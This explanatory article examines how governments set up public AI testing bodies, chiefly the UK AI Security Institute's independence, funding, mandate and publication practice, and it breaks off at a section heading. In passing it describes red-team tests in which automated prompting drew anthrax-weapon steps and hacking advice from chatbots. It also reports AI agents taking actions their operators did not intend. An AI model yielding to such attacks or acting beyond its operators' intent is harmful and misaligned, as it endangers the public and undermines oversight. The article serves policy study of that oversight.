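# How governments set up public AI security research bodies: independence, mandates and publication rules

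## Why governments fund their own AI testers, and what independence means for them

An AI security research body is a publicly funded team that tests AI models or researches their risks. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, counted seven jurisdictions with a similar body by autumn 2024. These bodies focus mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Some are part of a ministry, while others belong to a standards agency, a research organisation or a regulator. This placement affects who can put pressure on them.

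These bodies mainly carry out evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. In 2026 The Indian Express carried a New York Times account of one such test at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Four testers asked a chatbot how to make an anthrax weapon. The chatbot refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a set of steps. Evaluation by an outside body before the developer releases a model is called pre-deployment testing.

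### What a developer's own tests leave open

A developer knows more about its model than anyone else, but it also earns money by releasing the model. It chooses which tests to run and which results to put in the system card, its own report on the model's capabilities, risks and tests. An honest company might run twenty tests and reasonably report only the fifteen it considers mature, but readers of the card would not know how the other five came out.

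The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding paper, justified government testing mainly by the need for verification. It said that most evaluation of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies, that neither governments nor other outsiders could check the results, and that developers shared no common standard of quality. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the institute, later said that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

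The obvious attraction of a public tester is that it has no product to sell. It may also know things that a private tester doesn't. Anyone testing whether a model helps with a weapon has to recognise a dangerous answer, and some of the relevant knowledge is secret. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology claimed that only governments can run evaluations on national security. That is too strong for the field as a whole, since companies and a few nonprofit groups were building safety evaluations before the institutes existed, but it is plausible for tests that depend on classified material.

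A company that pays to develop a good test has little reason to share it with competitors, but a public body can give it to everyone, as UK AISI does with its testing software, Inspect. A public body can also pass information between firms when competition law and concerns about intellectual property keep them from sharing it directly.

A public testing body usually does not hold the models it tests. The developer does, and often grants access under a voluntary agreement, with no legal duty to do so. Accounts differ on how much access this provides. The AI Security Institute advertises "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, while the New York Times reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how companies train and create the top models. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless "approaches" is meant fairly loosely.

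These bodies often lack legal power too. The British institute's founding paper gave it no say over releases, and techUK (2024), a trade association for technology companies, reported that the institute describes itself as a "supplementary layer of oversight". Its tests serve as early warnings but do not certify a model as safe, and the founding paper acknowledged that evaluations might fail to find the limits of what a system can do.

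Araujo and colleagues grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" of technical teams within government. Each institute's mandate (the tasks and subjects that a government assigns to a body) was confined to the safety of advanced AI, and none had regulatory powers. Their funding differed widely. Araujo and colleagues listed £100 million until 2030 for Britain and $10 million for 2024/25 for the United States, but found no clear figure for Japan. At the time of the comparison, only the British institute had published substantial evaluation work. The American institute had detailed plans, and the Japanese institute had announced that it would do no research and development of its own.

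Araujo and colleagues thought the institutes' lack of powers was partly an advantage, because it kept them small, quick and out of political fights. They also suggested that government status helped the institutes negotiate for access to models, since a company that refused could expect tougher rules. That leverage depends on companies believing the threat, so testers have much less of it if their government has publicly ruled out regulation.

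### Independence from whom

People who call a testing body independent usually mean that it is independent of AI companies, so no developer can shape its findings through money, jobs or access. A body can also be independent of ministers, meaning that politicians do not steer its everyday decisions. Independence from security agencies means that intelligence and defence services do not choose what it tests or what it may reveal.

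A hypothetical country sets up a Model Testing Office. The treasury funds it entirely, its employees may not own shares in AI companies, and the law requires developers to hand over their models, so no company has power over the Office. But the technology minister appoints the director, can dismiss her without giving a reason, and reads every report before publication. The signals intelligence agency lends the Office half of its cyber testers, on condition that the agency decides which cyber findings are secret.

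The Office discovers that a new model can break into the control software of water utilities. The minister has just announced that every hospital will use this model, and asks the Office to delay its report until after the election. The agency wants to exploit the same weakness abroad, so it classifies the details. The public learns nothing, even though the developer has not asked anyone to suppress the finding.

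These kinds of independence can conflict. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, argue that an agency cannot serve both politicians and the firms it regulates, so one with little independence from politicians should have a good deal of independence from firms. If that is right, giving a testing body more independence from ministers may allow companies more influence over it. Close ties to the security services also limit a testing body's independence, but they provide the classified knowledge that makes a public tester worth having.

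Political scientists say that regulatory capture occurs when a public body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to examine. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form in 1971, when he argued that industries generally acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. Gilardi and Maggetti's signs of an agency's distance from its industry include how often people move between the two, how often the two meet, whether the agency has enough money and a suitable internal organisation, what other jobs its chair and board members hold, and how much outsiders influence its decisions.

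If these are seen as channels of capture, most of them apply fairly directly to AI testing. Many people who can test frontier models learned how at the companies that build them. UK AISI pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000 a year, and many of its staff gave up pay packages worth millions. Anyone who expects to return to one of those companies has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Financial interests are easier to deal with. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic, one of the companies whose models it tests, and sold his stake after he joined the institute.

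Companies can influence a testing body without bribes or job offers when they control its access to models. The older literature on regulators hardly prepares readers for this. A bank supervisor can demand the books, but a testing body that works by voluntary agreement has to ask for the next model from the company it has just criticised.

Capture is still a risk, but it is not inevitable. Gilardi and Maggetti found that European regulators were neither systematically captured by industry nor systematically under political control. The regulators heavily involved in European networks, which supply outside expertise and allies, were the most independent of the firms they oversaw. This is somewhat encouraging for the AI institutes, which have their own international network, though the European regulators also had legal powers to fall back on.

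### Independence on paper and in practice

A body's formal independence is what the rules guarantee it, while its actual independence is how freely it works in practice. The distinction comes from research on central banks and regulators, where scholars first scored the independence granted by statute and then found that these scores show little about independence in practice.

In *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies* (2012), the political scientists Hanretty and Koop built an index from a survey of 175 regulators around the world. For each agency, they asked how long the head's term was by law, whether it could be renewed, whether and on what grounds the head could be dismissed, and whether the head could hold another public office. They also asked whether the law stated that the agency was independent, and who controlled its budget, internal organisation and staff.

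Earlier indices had weighted the answers by judgement or simply averaged them. Hanretty and Koop treated formal independence as a hidden quantity and estimated the weights from the data, much as a statistician works out from pupils' answers which exam questions separate the strong from the weak. In their model agency *i* has an amount θᵢ of formal independence, and its underlying response to item *j* is

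x*ᵢⱼ = αⱼ + βⱼθᵢ + εᵢⱼ

where αⱼ reflects how demanding the item is and εᵢⱼ is random error. A set of thresholds then turns this continuous value into one of the answers on the questionnaire. The weight βⱼ measures how sharply the item distinguishes agencies with more formal independence from agencies with less. If it is near zero, the item says nothing about the matter.

Four items failed this test: who appoints the head, who appoints the board, whether the agency has sole charge of its field, and whether it must report to the legislature. The first was a surprise, because every index that the two scholars knew of had included it. The items on money barely passed. In the table of weights in their later article, control of the budget gets 0.16 and the source of funding 0.13, against 1.52 for whether the head may hold another public office. A low weight means that the budget rule is a poor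 guide to the rest of the statute, but a minister who controls the money can still use it to put pressure on the agency.

The index measures only independence from politicians, not from industry. It deliberately leaves out the breadth of an agency's powers, because an agency can have few powers and use them freely. For the same reason, a lack of regulatory authority does not by itself make an AI tester dependent.

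Hanretty and Koop's later article, *Shall the law set them free?*, tested whether formal independence leads to independence in practice at 87 regulators in 17 Western European countries. They could not observe interference directly, so they traced the careers of 321 chief executives and measured how quickly regulators changed heads and how often a new head arrived within six months of a change of government. The raw correlation between formal independence and this measure of actual independence was 0.03, which is practically zero.

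A modest relationship between formal and actual independence does appear after controlling for other differences between countries, such as respect for the rule of law and the number of political actors whose consent a government needs. A rise of one standard deviation in formal independence goes with a rise of about 0.2 in actual independence, on a scale whose standard deviation is 0.82. Respect for the rule of law had by far the largest effect.

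In the cases behind these numbers, governments rarely dismissed an agency head outright. Much more often they waited for the head's term to end and declined to renew it, which a rule against dismissal does not prevent. Portugal's government did this to the chairman of its competition authority after he quarrelled with ministers over action against former state-owned utilities.

A public body may also be freer in practice than its statute suggests. In Commonwealth countries, for example, statutes often give ministers wide powers that nobody expects them to use routinely. Among 16 regulators that Gilardi and Maggetti plot, Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority look more independent in practice than on paper, while Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms agency look less so.

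All this evidence rests on rough proxies. A head who stays for a long time may simply be obedient, though Hanretty and Koop checked the careers of the longest-serving heads and saw little sign of this. Applying the index to AI bodies is a more basic problem, because it covers agencies that stand outside the ministerial hierarchy and have their own rules to score. A team within a ministry may have neither that separation nor its own rules. The index's items are still useful as questions to ask about such a team, even where a total score would mean little.

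### Six questions for any testing body

1. What is the legal basis? A body that rests on a ministerial decision can vanish by another one, while a statute takes a legislature to undo.
2. Who appoints and removes the head? The appointing power may say little about the rest of the statute, but Hanretty and Koop allow that it could affect conduct, and the end of a term matters as much as its beginning.
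3. Who sets the budget, and for how long? A settlement of several years outlasts a quarrel. An annual one may not.
4. Who sets the research agenda? Someone who can't alter a finding may still be able to prevent the test.
5. On what right does access to models rest: a legal duty, a contract or the developer's goodwill?
6. Who has publication control, the power to decide whether, when and in what form findings become public?

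The questions about law, leadership and money come largely from the study of regulators. American scholarship uses a similar list. *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*, by Datla and Revesz, considers protection from removal, authority over budgets and authority over communications with Congress, among other signs. Authority over communications with Congress is similar to control over publication. Testers also require questions about agenda and access, because they produce knowledge and can do so only if they have the model. Each question should be answered both from the rules and from what happened in practice.

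### The case for and against publishing

Publication lets parliaments, journalists and rival researchers check both the developer and the tester. If the developer's system card and the tester's public report disagree, outsiders can ask why. Publication also gives the tester some protection against capture, because anyone can read a lenient report.

Publishing test methods also helps other teams replicate the work, a more technical reason for publication that is perhaps underrated. Testers can underestimate a model because they did not find the right way to draw out its abilities, a problem that the British founding paper named as a subject for research. Other teams can only discover such a miss if they know what the first team tried. Publication also warns the public. A bank, a hospital or a government with no testers of its own can prepare for a new kind of attack once it learns of it.

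But publication can also enable misuse, because a full account of how testers broke a safeguard shows others how to break it. That is a good reason to withhold the method for a while, but a poor reason to withhold the result. UK AISI's testers got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, and knowing that figure alone helps an attacker very little. Delaying the details gives developers time to repair the fault, which is how much of software security already works.

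Protecting trade secrets is a second reason to withhold findings. Testers see unreleased models, so competitors could learn from their reports what a company is building. Editing the reports can usually prevent this, as long as the developer can't label every embarrassing finding a secret.

Loss of access is harder to address, because a company that cooperates voluntarily may withdraw over a finding that is accurate and safe to publish but embarrassing. A tester that foresees this has a reason to soften its wording or report privately. Private reporting may well improve a model sooner than public criticism would. UK AISI, for example, gives its results to the companies, which try to fix the faults and report back. But nobody else can then tell whether a company made a fix or whether it worked.

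Governments as well as companies can stop test findings from reaching the public, as the halt to the American testing centre's public reports in 2026 showed. In the founding paper for its testing body, Britain promised to share findings with other countries where this could happen "safely, securely and appropriately". That wording leaves open who decides what is appropriate.

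## The UK AI Security Institute: a research team inside a ministry

Ministers set up UK AISI by announcement rather than by act of Parliament, and they renamed it and moved it between departments the same way. Its independence therefore depends mainly on how ministers choose to behave.

### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary announced the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team with an initial £100 million. Its jobs were to research the safety of advanced AI, find uses for AI in public services and strengthen Britain's own AI capabilities. That November the government turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the institute kept the safety research and testing, while the other jobs stayed with policy officials. The testers therefore did not have to recommend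 AI to hospitals while also reporting its dangers, though both groups still worked for the same secretary of state.

In the founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) told the institute to evaluate advanced AI systems, carry out basic research on making them safer, and pass information between governments, companies, researchers and the public. The evaluations were to cover misuse, harm to society, the strength of safeguards and loss of human control. The department let the institute change its activities as long as it kept to its mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. That mission is broad enough to justify nearly any research on advanced AI, but it would not stop a minister from cutting any of that research.

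The department also said that the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". This fitted the government's policy of leaving AI to the existing regulators in each sector. It also made scientific sense, because evaluation methods were immature in 2023 and a regulator that approved models based on them would have given the public assurances it couldn't support.

The drawback was that the institute had to ask AI companies for access to their models. Sunak had announced earlier in 2023 that the leading companies would give the Taskforce priority access to their systems. The department could say only that it would "seek" the same access for the institute.

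### What it means to be part of a department

The AI Security Institute describes itself on its home page as a directorate, an ordinary division of a ministry. It has no separate legal identity, and its staff are civil servants, who in British constitutional practice act in the name of ministers. No rule governs the institute's independence, so a minister who told it to drop a line of research would not be breaking one.

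The Civil Service Code, which has a basis in statute, gives staff some protection. It requires officials to be honest and objective, so a minister can't properly order them to falsify a result. But the code leaves ministers free to choose what the institute studies and which findings it publishes.

In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, used this kind of authority to break up DSIT. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, along with responsibility for AI strategy and for the use of AI across the public sector. Burnham also created a new AI Taskforce, separate from the 2023 one, to pursue the opportunities of AI for growth and public services. The move brought the institute closer to the prime minister, but it still shares a department with the officials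 who promote AI.

Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* described a stronger centre for AI policy after the change, but also reported critics' fears that the government would lose focus on AI safety. A statute would have preserved the institute and its duties during the reorganisation. It might not have prevented the move, since governments also reassign statutory bodies between departments.

Burnham's appearance before senior MPs on 30 November 2026 shows how directly a prime minister can now use the institute. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked the institute to publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks of AI. He also said it would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and offered its expertise to other countries.

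The institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), sent the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that they warned AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but called themselves "highly uncertain" about the pace. This warning became public through political control, which would equally have allowed Burnham to keep the letter private.

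The Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers government departments, so members of the public can request the institute's records from its parent department. Several exemptions closely match the institute's work. Officials can withhold unfinished research that they intend to publish, information that would harm a company's commercial interests, and material on the development of policy, but they must weigh the public interest in releasing it. They can withhold information that comes from or relates to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, without weighing the public interest. Closer work with the security agencies therefore increases the share of the institute's records that officials can withhold.

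Parliament's oversight of the institute is also fairly loose. Byrne (2026), who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, complained to the institute's director in a letter of 7 September 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, about how the institute had handled a request for a meeting. The committee had asked in July and heard nothing definite until September, when the institute proposed a date when MPs would be away at their party conferences. The institute did give evidence on 13 October, on a panel with senior government officials, as the committee recorded in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

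The breakup of DSIT also made it less clear which MPs should examine the institute. Byrne's committee formally covers the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, while the institute belongs to the Cabinet Office. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, holds posts in both departments.

### The money

Published figures for the institute's funding seem to conflict, mostly because they cover different periods. The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year. An opinion piece in Mint gives the same annual budget but also says the institute received £240 million from the government in 2025.

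The two figures are compatible if the government promised the £240 million in 2025 to cover several years. Over four years it would come to £60 million a year, close to the institute's own figure. This is the most likely explanation because the government held a spending review in 2025, and these reviews set departments' budgets for several years.

The Indian Express reported in May 2026 that the institute had £360 million in government funding. This total probably combines the Taskforce's initial £100 million with the later multi-year settlement of £240 million, and smaller sums or rounding could account for the remaining £20 million. It cannot include the extra £120 million of October 2026, which came after the report. The £100 million until 2030 that Araujo and colleagues listed in 2024 seems to cover only the initial funding.

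HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the additional £120 million, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists it among the measures in that month's Budget. The Treasury did not say what period the money covers, although it specified three years for the extra money for a separate institute on the economics of AI. The £120 million would raise the AI Security Institute's annual funding from £66 million to about £106 million if spread over three years, or nearly triple it if spent in one. If none of the published sums overlap, total government backing is now about £480 million.

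This is a lot of money for a testing body. In 2023 the department promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024/25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed that much. The institute also relies on the government for computing power. It has priority access to public computers worth more than £1.5 billion, which are not part of its budget.

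The Budget included £40 million in new AI security funding for a National Agentic Security Unit, separate from UK AISI. The unit will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) go out of control. UK AISI remains mainly a research and testing team, while other parts of the state handle emergencies.

### Staff and leaders

The Indian Express put the institute's staff at roughly 100 in May 2026. That is probably too low, because the institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, and it also employs people in policy, operations and strategy.

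Most staff earn no more than £145,000. The institute's job advertisements have reached salaries like this by adding an allowance for technical skills to ordinary civil service pay. If 100 people each earned that much, their salaries would total £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the annual budget. The institute could therefore afford to pay its best researchers considerably more, but it probably needs to keep salaries somewhat in line with the rest of the civil service.

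Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, has chaired the institute since it was the Taskforce. The advisory board, whose members include the machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and people from national security, also carried over from the Taskforce. The founding paper gave the board an advisory role without power to appoint or dismiss the director, and it set no fixed term for the chair or the chief executive. Only the ordinary civil service rules therefore govern the head's term and grounds for dismissal, which Hanretty and Koop ask about.

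The full-time leadership changed during 2026. In June the interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of GCHQ. By early September Henry de Zoete was director, and by the end of November he shared the title with Nate Burnikell. Hanretty and Koop treat a new head soon after a change of prime minister as one sign of political influence, but an interim director is due for replacement anyway, so de Zoete's appointment is weak evidence of interference.

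Until September 2026 the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI, which shows the institute's closeness to ministers. She had led OpenAI's governance team before joining the institute. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would give up both posts for personal reasons and become both vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the new AI Taskforce. She also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

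Narayan thanked her for building the institute and for setting up AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for AI infrastructure. A technical leader with access to the prime minister can make sure he hears a serious finding quickly. But the same person was helping to expand an industry whose products her colleagues tested. Even if she kept the jobs separate, outsiders could not easily check.

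### The change of name and mandate in 2025

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on". He said its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination.

This misstated the written mandate on bias. The founding paper had named harm to society as one of four early priorities for testing, and under that heading it listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination, as well as privacy and effects on democracy. It also suggested tools for finding bias in training data. But the paper had not made freedom of speech a subject of research, so Kyle was ruling out work the institute had never been assigned.

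The meaning of "security" had also changed. In 2023 the department defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attack, and AI safety as preventing physical, psychological, social or economic harm from AI. Kyle used "security" to mean protection from threats to the nation and crimes against its citizens. Under the 2023 definitions, the institute's main work would still count as safety.

He added a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He named the institute's partners in defence and security, including the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ. The founding paper had already promised to draw on the national security community, and these partnerships brought the institute closer to it.

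The table compares the mandate before and after the change with the research areas that the institute gave as examples in mid-2026.

| Subject | Founding paper, 2023 | Kyle's statement, 2025 | Institute's examples, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Included | Included | Included |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Included | Included | Not listed, though testing continued |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not named | New team | Not listed |
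| Loss of human control | Included | Named as a possible risk | Alignment, control and autonomy |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Included | Not named | Human influence |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Excluded | Not listed |

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, objected to the removal of bias from the AI Security Institute's remit and said it was unclear where the government would now deal with such harms. Kyle answered that his department handled them elsewhere, through a funding competition for ways to reduce bias and its work on the safe adoption of AI. This has some merit, since experts on nerve agents have no special skill in judging discrimination. But as he described those programmes, neither included the tests of frontier models for bias planned in the founding paper.

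The research since 2025 supports Kyle's claim of continuity in some areas. By mid-2026 the institute was still working on alignment (whether AI systems behave as their makers intend) and on ways to oversee systems that don't. It published a large study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people, so some research on society continued. Kyle had also promised tests of models from any country, open or closed. The institute later found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed the best closed models in cyber skills by four to seven months.

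The technical research therefore changed less than the new name suggested. The institute mainly lost its work on bias and discrimination, where the people most likely to be harmed may have no connection with national security. A minister could remove this work with a written statement because no law had assigned it to the institute.

### People from the companies and the agencies

Many of the institute's staff come from organisations with a stake in its findings. Leung came from OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The founding paper also proposed bringing in company staff on secondment, meaning they would work at the institute while still employed by their companies.

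Former employees of AI developers know where a company's tests are likely to be weak, so a public tester that hires them is harder to mislead. But someone who spent years at a developer may also share its view of which risks are serious. A person on secondment has even more reason to stay on good terms with the company, because they have a job there to return to.

General civil service rules cover some of this. Officials must declare shareholdings and business interests that their work could affect. When they leave, the Business Appointment Rules let the government delay a new job or attach conditions, such as a temporary ban on lobbying. These rules are better at restricting a senior official who wants to lobby former colleagues than at restricting a researcher who knows in detail how the government tests models, because that knowledge is hard to separate from ordinary expertise.

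A case at ARIA, a British public agency that funds research, shows why MPs worry about conflicts of interest. In *AI safety and ARIA governance*, a letter of September 2026, the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (2026) questioned Matt Clifford's new lobbying role at Anthropic. Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, intended to keep chairing ARIA. She asked whether some conflicts are too large to manage by stepping out of particular decisions. The same question applies to a testing body whose senior staff may have worked for most of the companies it tests.

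Recruits from the intelligence agencies bring classified knowledge, but also a different loyalty. They come from organisations that habitually keep findings secret, sometimes for good reasons. Beaumont, a former GCHQ official, ran the institute while it worked with the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ.

That relationship has practical benefits. In the summer of 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI itself took actions during tests or development that their operators had not intended. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) said that the institute had stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results, and was tightening its test environments with advice from the NCSC. The agency has thus helped the institute correct its own mistakes, but as a close partner it is hardly an independent inspector.

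### Partnerships with the companies it tests

The institute's parent departments have also wanted investment, data centres and help with public services from AI companies. DSIT signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, the month the institute was renamed, and another with OpenAI that July. Such memorandums record what both sides intend to do and usually have no legal force. The institute has its own memorandum with Google DeepMind for joint research.

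In October 2026 the Treasury combined the two kinds of relationship in one package. It gave UK AISI its additional £120 million and announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would support a new AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £200 million in model credits, which pay for use of the companies' models. The government contributed £100 million to the lab. The credits go to the lab and not to the testers, so they do not pay for any evaluation, but they give the government a reason to avoid falling out with either company.

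No public evidence shows that a partnership has changed any of the institute's findings. Pressure from a partnership would more likely affect earlier, less visible decisions, such as how firmly to press a company for access or whether to publish an awkward result in the week of an investment announcement.

Ministers have sometimes described the institute's job as supporting growth as well as safety. In a written answer of March 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) said that the institute works with the national security community to ensure that AI "delivers on its potential for UK growth", and with companies to manage risks. This could reflect the government's usual argument that people adopt technology they trust. Supporting growth is still an odd task for a testing body, because its most useful finding might be that a profitable model is not ready for release.

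### The argument over a statute

Before the 2024 election, Computer Weekly reported that the Commons science committee wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if existing regulators lacked the powers they needed. The committee was also concerned by reports that the institute had failed to get some models for pre-deployment testing, despite the companies' promises in 2023.

The Labour government that followed promised to consult shortly on binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, and to put the institute on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cited media reports that the planned bill would also make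 the AI Security Institute an arm's-length body, meaning a public organisation that runs its daily affairs separately from ministers.

These plans would have solved different problems. A statute could protect the institute's budget, director and right to publish without forcing any company to hand over a model. Binding rules could force companies to do so, but the testers could still be under a minister's control.

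By April 2026 the government's emphasis had shifted. When an MP or peer asked about requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive capabilities, Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, and that the institute's role was to build evidence. Regulation at the point of use suits a diagnostic tool in a hospital, but it fits frontier models less well, since the incidents of that summer happened during testing and development, before any public use.

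Pressure for legislation grew over the year. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June, a speaker called for AI principles to be put into law and quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that the government's approach was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In September the science committee asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Three days later, in a statement to Parliament, Narayan offered money, guidance from the NCSC and a bill on cyber security, but no bill on frontier AI.

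The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the most detailed demand on 18 November in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee praised the institute and identified ten gaps in the law around it. It argued that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when the company and the public testers disagree about a risk.

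The committee proposes that Parliament pass a bill in its next session to create a regulator separate from UK AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training, and delay or ban a release. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, and AISI would supply the technical evidence.

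The arguments for leaving the institute informal are speed and trust. The institute describes itself as a startup inside government, and in April 2026 it released findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it. Companies may also be more willing to show their weaknesses to researchers who cannot fine them. The committee accepted part of this argument, saying that voluntary cooperation had made the institute's work possible and should be protected.

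Separating the regulator from the testers is meant to preserve that trust, but it may do so only partly, because companies have a reason to be guarded with the institute too once its evidence can lead to a ban. However, trust has not guaranteed access, and the institute did not get to test a major model later in 2026. A company is most likely to withhold a model when it expects trouble, which is when the public most needs the model tested.

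The argument for informality is weaker against a statute that covers only the institute, because fixed terms for the director or a right to publish would take nothing from the companies. However, Parliament might write a mandate that soon went out of date, and an institute at arm's length from government could lose some of its access to the prime minister and to secret intelligence. Legal powers over developers would face a further obstacle, because most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China. Britain could set conditions for selling a model to British customers, but controlling how a company trains one abroad would be much harder.

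At the end of November 2026, Burnham still relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. He asked them to be transparent, offered them independent evaluation by UK AISI and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. He also called for an international agreement to let independent experts check how developers manage risks, and hoped to conclude it at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. The domestic law he promised to pass, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, covers the defences of essential services and does not give the institute power to require developers to provide their models.

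## What the UK institute publishes and what it withholds

UK AISI has no statute, and the nearest thing it has to a publication rule is its February 2024 statement, *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. The institute keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests, and it aims to publish "a select portion" of its results. It restricts information that is proprietary, sensitive or related to national security.

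The institute has a good reason to withhold some of its methods, because a developer that knew the test questions in advance could train a model to pass without removing the underlying danger. The restriction on results is less clearly defined, since "sensitive" could cover both instructions for making a nerve agent and a finding that would embarrass a minister. Three months earlier, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had promised "publicly accountable evaluations". The public can hardly hold the institute to account for how it selects the results it releases, because it makes that selection in private.

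In November 2024, AISI repeated in *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* that it could not release everything, because results often contain sensitive material. If the institute has published nothing about a model, the model may have done well, done badly or never been tested.

### More open than its own rule

The institute's practice has become more open than the 2024 statement suggests. It announced in February 2024 that it had begun pre-deployment testing, but the results stayed private for most of that year. In October AISI wrote that it had conducted several pre-deployment tests and reported results for four models. Going by the titles in AISI's list of posts, its first report on a single pre-deployment test came in November and covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One on OpenAI's o1 followed a month later. By 2026 AISI routinely published reports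 on named models.

The institute also publishes much about its methods, despite the promise of confidentiality. It released its testing software, Inspect, in April 2024 and has since released ready-made tests and tools for reading transcripts. In June 2026 it released parts of the engineering behind its evaluations. It can still keep some of its test tasks secret. A research agenda from May 2025 sets out its priorities and the main risks it studies.

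The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first issued in December 2025, pools two years of tests. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, the institute found a way past the protections of every system it tested. Over several generations of models, the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak (a method that defeats a model's safety rules across many requests) rose from minutes to several hours. Some systems outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of biology and chemistry knowledge. The institute presented these findings as data for decision-makers and avoided recommending policies.

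A report that pools results across products can disclose a worrying trend without revealing which product an attacker should choose. It also keeps the company with the weakest product from being identified.

The institute seems to publish more detail on some subjects than on others. Several of its 2026 posts cover how well a named frontier model can hack, but none from that year has a title or summary about how much such a model helps with a biological or chemical weapon. The two biology posts from October 2026 cover safeguards for open protein models and whether coding agents can rebuild published biological tools. This is roughly what one would expect if the institute withheld results for the reasons it gives, since defenders can fix weaknesses in a computer network after a warning but can't do the same for the human body.

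### From test to publication

The table follows a finding from the choice of a model to its release, and compares each step with the 2024 statement.

| Step | What the 2024 statement provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model | Selection by estimated risk, using the computing power spent on training and how widely people will be able to use the model | What happens when a developer says no |
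| Testing | Question sets, attacks by experts, studies of human users, tests of agents | How long the testers get, and with which version |
| Private report | Feedback to the developer, with no warranty of accuracy | Its form, its timing and whether the developer must respond |
| Developer review of a draft | Nothing | The whole step |
| Decision to publish | A "select portion" of results, with the three restrictions | Who decides, and by when |
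| Form of release | Nothing | Why one result becomes a report and another a paragraph in a system card |

Developers have described some of the private reporting. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) mentions joint attacks on its safeguards against biological misuse and "rapid feedback loops" for fixing faults. The AI Security Institute says its close work with companies lets it support their safety decisions. So a developer normally learns of a weakness before the public does.

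It is much less clear whether developers also read the public version before it is published. A company has fair grounds to ask for this, because it can correct factual errors and point out passages that expose a fault it hasn't yet fixed. But it could also ask for softer wording or later publication. The institute did not state in either its April report on Mythos Preview or its August report on the live-internet runs whether the developers had seen a draft.

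### Claude Mythos Preview in April

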